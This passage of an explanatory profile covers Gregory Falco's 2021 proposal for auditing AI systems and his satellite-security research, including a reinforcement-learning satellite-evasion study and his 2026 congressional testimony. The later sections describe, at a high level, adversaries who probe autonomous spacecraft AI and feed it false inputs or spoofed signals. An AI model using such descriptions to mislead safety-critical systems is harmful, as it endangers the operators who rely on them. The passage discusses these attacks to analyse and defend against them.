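Insurers call this attribution risk, the difficulty of working out what caused an accident and what it cost. The manufacturer can blame the garage, which can blame the software. The authors propose a "chain of custody", in which everyone who works on the car is insured and accredited for that type of system.

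They don't take the example further, but the three requirements would apply to it. The manufacturer's assessment should have listed wheel repairs as a risk to the sensors and included an instruction for garages to recalibrate them afterward. The audit trail would show whether the readings shifted during the repair and whether anyone recalibrated the sensors. Adherence would cover any local rule about who may do such work.

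Suppose the log shows that the sensors were accurate in the morning, a garage changed a wheel at noon without recalibrating them, and the car crashed at three. The garage's insurer probably pays. If the garage did recalibrate and the car wrongly reported that its sensors were fine, the manufacturer looks responsible. If the assessment never mentioned wheel repairs, the garage has a decent defense, because nobody warned it. Without a log, the two insurers would argue over who was responsible.

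An audit would not have prevented this crash. An auditor who visits once a year can check that the recorder works and that the manufacturer warns garages about the sensors, but won't be there when a mechanic skips a step. The benefit would come later, if the manufacturer learned from the log and changed the car or its instructions.

### Who would make companies do it?

Falco and colleagues named three possible enforcers of audits. One was insurers, which could refuse to cover a system unless it had an assessment and continuous logs. Most companies need insurance, so this could spread audits without a new law. But an insurer competing for customers might not want to be the first to require this.

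Courts could enforce audits through lawsuits. The authors imagine a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian its sensors failed to recognize. A court might decide that reasonable care required a "guardian driver" in the front seat, and hold the company liable for not having one. As the technology improved, the court might require something else, such as up-to-date training data. Cyber Crossroads also dealt with this standard of care, and Falco may have brought the idea to the paper, though it could also have come from his co-author Frank Pasquale, a law professor.

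Government agencies have the most direct power because they can fine a company or close it down, but the authors preferred to start with incentives such as tax breaks while regulators learned more about the risks.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose that client, and one with a reputation for strictness may not find many others. Economists call this a principal-agent problem because the auditor is supposed to work for the public but the company pays it.

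Falco and his co-authors wrote that AI auditors were not then legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety, but that an auditor's reputation would suffer if a system it had approved later failed. They suggested that professional societies, trade organizations or federal bodies could eventually license auditors, and fine or bar those who behaved unethically. Ideally, the penalties would outweigh anything a client could offer. They said this was already largely true of financial auditors.

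This answer is too optimistic. The paper mentions Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts, but treats it as an exception. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had licenses and a reputation to lose, but it was also earning large consulting fees from Enron, and it approved the accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect audit firms and restricting the other services they could sell to audit clients. If financial auditors are more careful now, inspections and limits on conflicts of interest are probably part of the reason, and the paper proposes neither for AI. Licensing by a trade organization could even make things worse if the audited companies ran it.

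Penalties also depend on someone noticing a bad audit. If a system fails only once in ten years, a careless auditor could collect fees for a long time before anyone found out.

The paper has better answers to lenient auditing elsewhere, although it doesn't use them for this purpose. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a good reason to reject a lenient auditor. If companies published their accident and near-miss data, outside researchers could see which auditors kept passing systems that went wrong.

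### After 2021

Others have since worked on what the paper left open. Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that a fixed set of audit standards would not keep up with AI, and proposed a permanent board to update them. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published work on how to audit the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

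An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The 2021 proposal would need some changes to fit these companies. Falco and his co-authors wanted each industry to have its own oversight board, which makes sense for cars or medical devices. But a general-purpose model might help a doctor, a bank and a programmer, and it isn't obvious which board should oversee it. Illinois also chose a legal requirement, whereas Falco and his co-authors had preferred to start with incentives. The law has the same basic idea as the paper, but that doesn't show that the paper influenced the law, since legislators could have taken the idea of an annual outside audit from finance.

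## What does he work on at Cornell, and where does AI fit in?

Falco's work at Cornell is mainly about protecting satellites and drones from attack, and AI is part of that engineering. He has helped train a neural network to steer a satellite away from an intruder, and has studied how false inputs could mislead spacecraft software. When he testified in Washington in April 2026, he discussed AI as a tool for Chinese intelligence, not as something to audit.

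### From power grids to orbit

Falco was already writing about space policy in 2018, the year he finished his doctorate. That June, President Trump backed the creation of a Space Force within the US military. A few weeks later, Falco argued that one of its first missions should be the cybersecurity of space systems. In *The Space Force Should Improve the Cybersecurity of Space Assets* (2018), his Harvard colleague Michael Sulmeyer called the idea "worthy of deep consideration".

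Falco's *Job One for Space Force* (2018) mainly proposed an information sharing and analysis center, through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. Members would have to report credible threats within a set time. The center would also work with its counterparts in electricity, oil and gas, and emergency services, because those industries rely on satellites. This connected space to the infrastructure he had studied at MIT. In 2021, he and his co-authors asked AI companies to share accident reports with the public.

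Falco's paper "Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems" followed in 2019. In September 2020 the White House issued a directive with the same title. The directive may have borrowed from the paper, though the title is fairly obvious.

In 2022, while at Johns Hopkins, he won a Young Faculty Award from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, for ORBITS, a blockchain-based security design for spacecraft that several parties share. For example, one organization might rent room for its camera on another's satellite. ORBITS takes a "zero-trust" approach, meaning that the system checks every request, even from parties already on board. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *On the Rise* (2022), the aim was to let parties cooperate even if they were adversaries. A blockchain suits this because no single party controls the record, though it can't show that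 the camera's owner is sending honest data.

In 2023 Falco moved to Cornell, where he directs the Aerospace ADVERSARY Lab. He had run a lab of the same name at Johns Hopkins. Wolverton describes the lab's work as protecting US space systems from hacking and directed energy weapons, such as lasers. Falco told him that most of the work becomes "highly classified" once it goes beyond the equations.

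### Dodging a satellite by listening to it

In *I Can Hear You Coming* (2025), Mehlman and Falco tested software that would let a satellite move away by itself when another satellite approaches. They used two fly-bys for the test. In October 2022 a Russian satellite called Luch came within 8.2 km of Intelsat 37e, a commercial communications satellite. Both satellites were in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. In January 2024 a second Luch came within 4.5 km of a Eutelsat satellite.

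Many satellites have no sensors for detecting other satellites nearby. The US Space Surveillance Network tracks about 45,000 objects from the ground, but updates each orbit only once to several times a day. Mehlman and Falco wanted to detect an intruding satellite, which they called the "cat", by its own radio transmissions. Satellites in low orbit would pick up the signal, locate its source and alert the target, or "mouse".

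The position comes from timing. Suppose the signal reaches one receiver 10 microseconds before another. Radio waves travel about 3 km in that time, so the cat is 3 km closer to the first receiver. In general,

τ = (dᵢ − d₁) / c

where τ is the time difference, dᵢ and d₁ are the cat's distances from receiver i and from a reference receiver, and c is the speed of light. One time difference fits many positions, but several together narrow them down.

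The simulation had 60 receivers in polar orbits, with roughly 10 to 25 of them inside the cat's radio beam at any time. Mehlman and Falco added random errors to the cat's true position rather than simulating the timing calculation at every step. They set the size of those errors using the Cramér-Rao lower bound, a theoretical limit on how accurate an unbiased estimate can be. Earlier researchers had come close to this limit, so the shortcut is reasonable, but it gives the mouse nearly the best information possible.

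Even so, the errors were large. With 60 receivers, they averaged 4.7 km and 2.4 km in two directions and 37.9 km in the third, mainly because of rare but extremely large errors. With 30 receivers, they reached thousands of kilometers. With 100, they fell below 250 meters, but the authors thought using that many receivers was unrealistic.

To steer the mouse, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the scores it receives. A small neural network takes in the mouse's position and speed and the latest estimates of the cat's position. It then chooses where the mouse should go. A separate controller works out the thrust, planning eight steps ahead but carrying out only the first before it plans again. The score for each step is

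r = 1 − c₁x − c₂f if the cat is more than 20 km away, and 0 otherwise

where x is the mouse's distance from its original position, f is the fuel it has just used, and c₁ and c₂ set how much each matters. Say the mouse loses 0.01 for every kilometer and 0.05 for fuel (invented numbers). If it moves 10 km and keeps clear of the cat, it scores 0.85. If it stays put and the cat comes within 20 km, it scores nothing. The network therefore learns to move, but not much farther than it has to.

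The mouse also has to move early, because it has a mass of 2,500 kg and can push with only 1 newton in each direction, about the weight of an apple. Ignoring orbital effects, that force would move it about 2.6 km in the first hour.

During training, the researchers first gave the network the cat's exact position, then gradually added the errors. The cat had no engine and drifted past on random paths. In the tests, the network could steer only when the software allowed it. The software estimated the odds that the cat was close, at a middle distance or far away, and used them to choose between letting the network steer, waiting and returning to the original position.

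The researchers then replayed the two Luch fly-bys with the mouse in the target's place. They trained three versions of the network and ran each 100 times per fly-by. For comparison, they tested a single engine burn, which is close to current industry practice, and a search program that looks for the best position at each moment without planning ahead.

| Method | Luch and Intelsat, 2022 | Second Luch and Eutelsat, 2024 |
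|---|---|---|
| Single burn | 135 ± 30.6 | 143 ± 23.9 |
| Search | 807 ± 23.3 | 568 ± 34.5 |
| Neural network | 821 ± 33.4 | 610 ± 38.2 |

The figures are average total scores with standard deviations. Mehlman and Falco wrote that the network "clearly outperforms" the others, which is too strong for the first fly-by, where it led the search by 14 points, less than either method's standard deviation. In the second, it led by 42 points, or about 7%. The network spent less time near the cat and used less fuel than the search did, but it strayed farther from its original position.

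With the single burn, the mouse spent the least time near the cat and used the least fuel. But the single burn could not bring the mouse back, and a run ended once the mouse strayed more than 50 km, so the score understates how well it did. An operator who only wanted to avoid the cat might still prefer it.

The biggest limitation is that the cat followed Luch's path in the tests whatever the mouse did. The researchers had reconstructed that path from infrequent orbit updates. The study therefore shows that a network can avoid a passing satellite using noisy radio data, but not that it could escape a pursuer that reacts or one that stops transmitting.

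### A standard for designing secure spacecraft

Falco also chaired the group that wrote an international standard for space cybersecurity for IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards. The standard grew out of a 2022 call to action with more than 40 co-authors, according to the working group's page, *P3536*. IEEE (2026) lists the standard as IEEE 3536-2026, *Standard for Space System Cybersecurity Design*. IEEE's board approved it on March 26, 2026, and IEEE published it on July 24.

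The standard sets out a process for designing a secure space system component by component, but it doesn't prescribe which encryption or software to use. Falco's group is writing specific security controls in a separate project, P3349. The controls will cover the ground system, the spacecraft, the link between them and the layer that joins the parts.

The component approach probably came from Viswanathan, Bailey and colleagues' *Secure by component*, a 2024 paper that Falco co-wrote with engineers from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation. IEEE's summary of the standard opens in almost the same words as the paper. *Secure by component* criticizes most existing guidance for not making security a main concern in the first stages of design. This matters for a satellite, for example, because nobody can easily replace a weak component once it is in orbit.

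Falco has said that more than 300 people from over 30 countries contributed. He prefers a process to a fixed list of requirements because a small research satellite and a military one need different protection. But a process is harder to check. An auditor could confirm that a satellite maker had followed each step, and the satellite might still be easy to hack. The 2021 audit paper, by contrast, called for rules that a system either passes or fails.

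### Sending the internet through space

Undersea cables carry about 95% of the world's international data traffic, and ships' anchors sometimes cut them. HEIST (Hybrid Space/Submarine Architecture Ensuring Infosec of Telecommunications) is a project to keep the most important data moving when cables are cut. Falco directs it with Hans Liwång of the Swedish Defence University, according to VCPost's *NATO Supports to Reroute Internet from Undersea Cables to Space* (2024).

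GeoGarage's *NATO funded project to reroute internet* (2025), a repost of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, lists two aims for the project. The first is to tell operators quickly where a cable has broken. Tom's Hardware's *NATO plans to build satellite links as backups to undersea cables* gives the target accuracy as within one meter. The second is to find more routes for data, including "something in the sky", as Falco put it.

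If an anchor cut a cable to Iceland, the system would detect and locate the fault, then bid automatically for room on satellites or other cables. It would send the high-priority traffic that way, perhaps hospital and emergency messages first. Most other traffic would have to wait or use another cable, because satellites can carry only a fraction of what a modern cable does.

NATO dates the project's launch to July 31, 2024, and puts the cost at $2.5 million. Its own grant covered only a small part of that, €400,000, according to Data Center Dynamics' *NATO funding subsea satellite connectivity resilience project*. The partners include Cornell, Johns Hopkins and universities in Iceland, Sweden and Switzerland. They planned a working prototype within two years, with a demonstration at Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology. In his April 2026 testimony, Falco cited a 2025 paper on the design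 but reported no results from a prototype.

### Telemetry as intelligence

Falco gave that testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission at a hearing on China's data strategy. In his written statement, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Falco, 2026), he argued that a drone's most valuable data is its telemetry, the routine data a machine reports about itself, rather than its pictures. A drone that stays in one place and draws steady power is probably watching something. Sudden movements and uneven power use could mean that it is chasing something or that somebody is testing it.

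One such record reveals little, but with records from thousands of drones over several months, an analyst could learn what is normal and notice when a new system is about to go into service. Falco called this "pattern of life". This analysis used to be impractical because people couldn't read that much telemetry, but he argued that machine learning has removed that limit.

He gave other examples of the same method. The sound outside a rocket test site can help narrow down the type of propellant, and instruments at a polar research station can detect a launch from disturbances in the upper atmosphere. A chip's power use can show when it is encrypting data.

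In *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), a hearing transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Commissioner Chris Slevin suggested that some people might find all this "overly theoretical" and asked for evidence that China could turn the data into useful intelligence. Falco replied that his own side could do it, and that leading Chinese universities had published research on reading power signals. He said China's intelligence services fund those universities, but he had no "smoking gun" and couldn't guarantee that the research had reached working systems.

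This was a fair answer, and more cautious than his written statement, where he wrote that the risk from Chinese components "is not hypothetical". His evidence shows that the method is possible and that Chinese researchers are interested in it, but not that China has used it to predict an American operation. Predicting an operation would also be harder than reading one chip in a laboratory, because the analyst would have to combine messy data from many machines without knowing who was using them or why.

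### Misleading a spacecraft

Falco also warned the commission about attacks on AI itself. A spacecraft that makes its own decisions relies on software models to interpret what its sensors detect. An adversary can approach it or send it signals, watch how it responds and work out how those models behave. The adversary can then feed it false data to disrupt its navigation or targeting. Falco cited a 2024 paper he wrote with Thummala and colleagues about using carefully designed inputs to degrade such systems.

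The mouse satellite might have this weakness. If an accomplice imitated the cat's signal from somewhere else, the mouse might flee from empty space, wasting fuel or even moving toward the real cat. Mehlman and Falco trained and tested their network with random errors, not the deliberate ones an attacker would introduce.

### What he asked Congress to do

Falco wanted tighter restrictions on foreign components in aerospace, defense and infrastructure, along with funding for trustworthy replacements. He supported recent limits on Chinese drone parts but said they had been hard on researchers and companies with no alternatives. He also asked for more American research stations and scientific partnerships abroad, and for government purchasing rules that favor secure design.

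Commissioner Jonathan Stivers asked whether American companies should have to disclose their agreements with Chinese ones. Falco was less keen on a new law and suggested that a "coalition of the willing" could set an example instead.

The closest he came to auditing was a proposal for foreign suppliers. He wrote that a supplier could earn trust through "verifiable security practices", so that buyers would consider how it builds a component as well as where the component comes from. Falco didn't say who should verify those practices, though an independent auditor would be an obvious choice. His proposal concerned the security of hardware and software in general, not whether an AI system is safe.

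He did not mention AI audits in his statement or his answers. Another witness, Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, came closer to the subject when she told the commission that AI needs independent evaluators to run tests openly and publish the results. Nobody asked Falco about her proposal, and he didn't bring it up.
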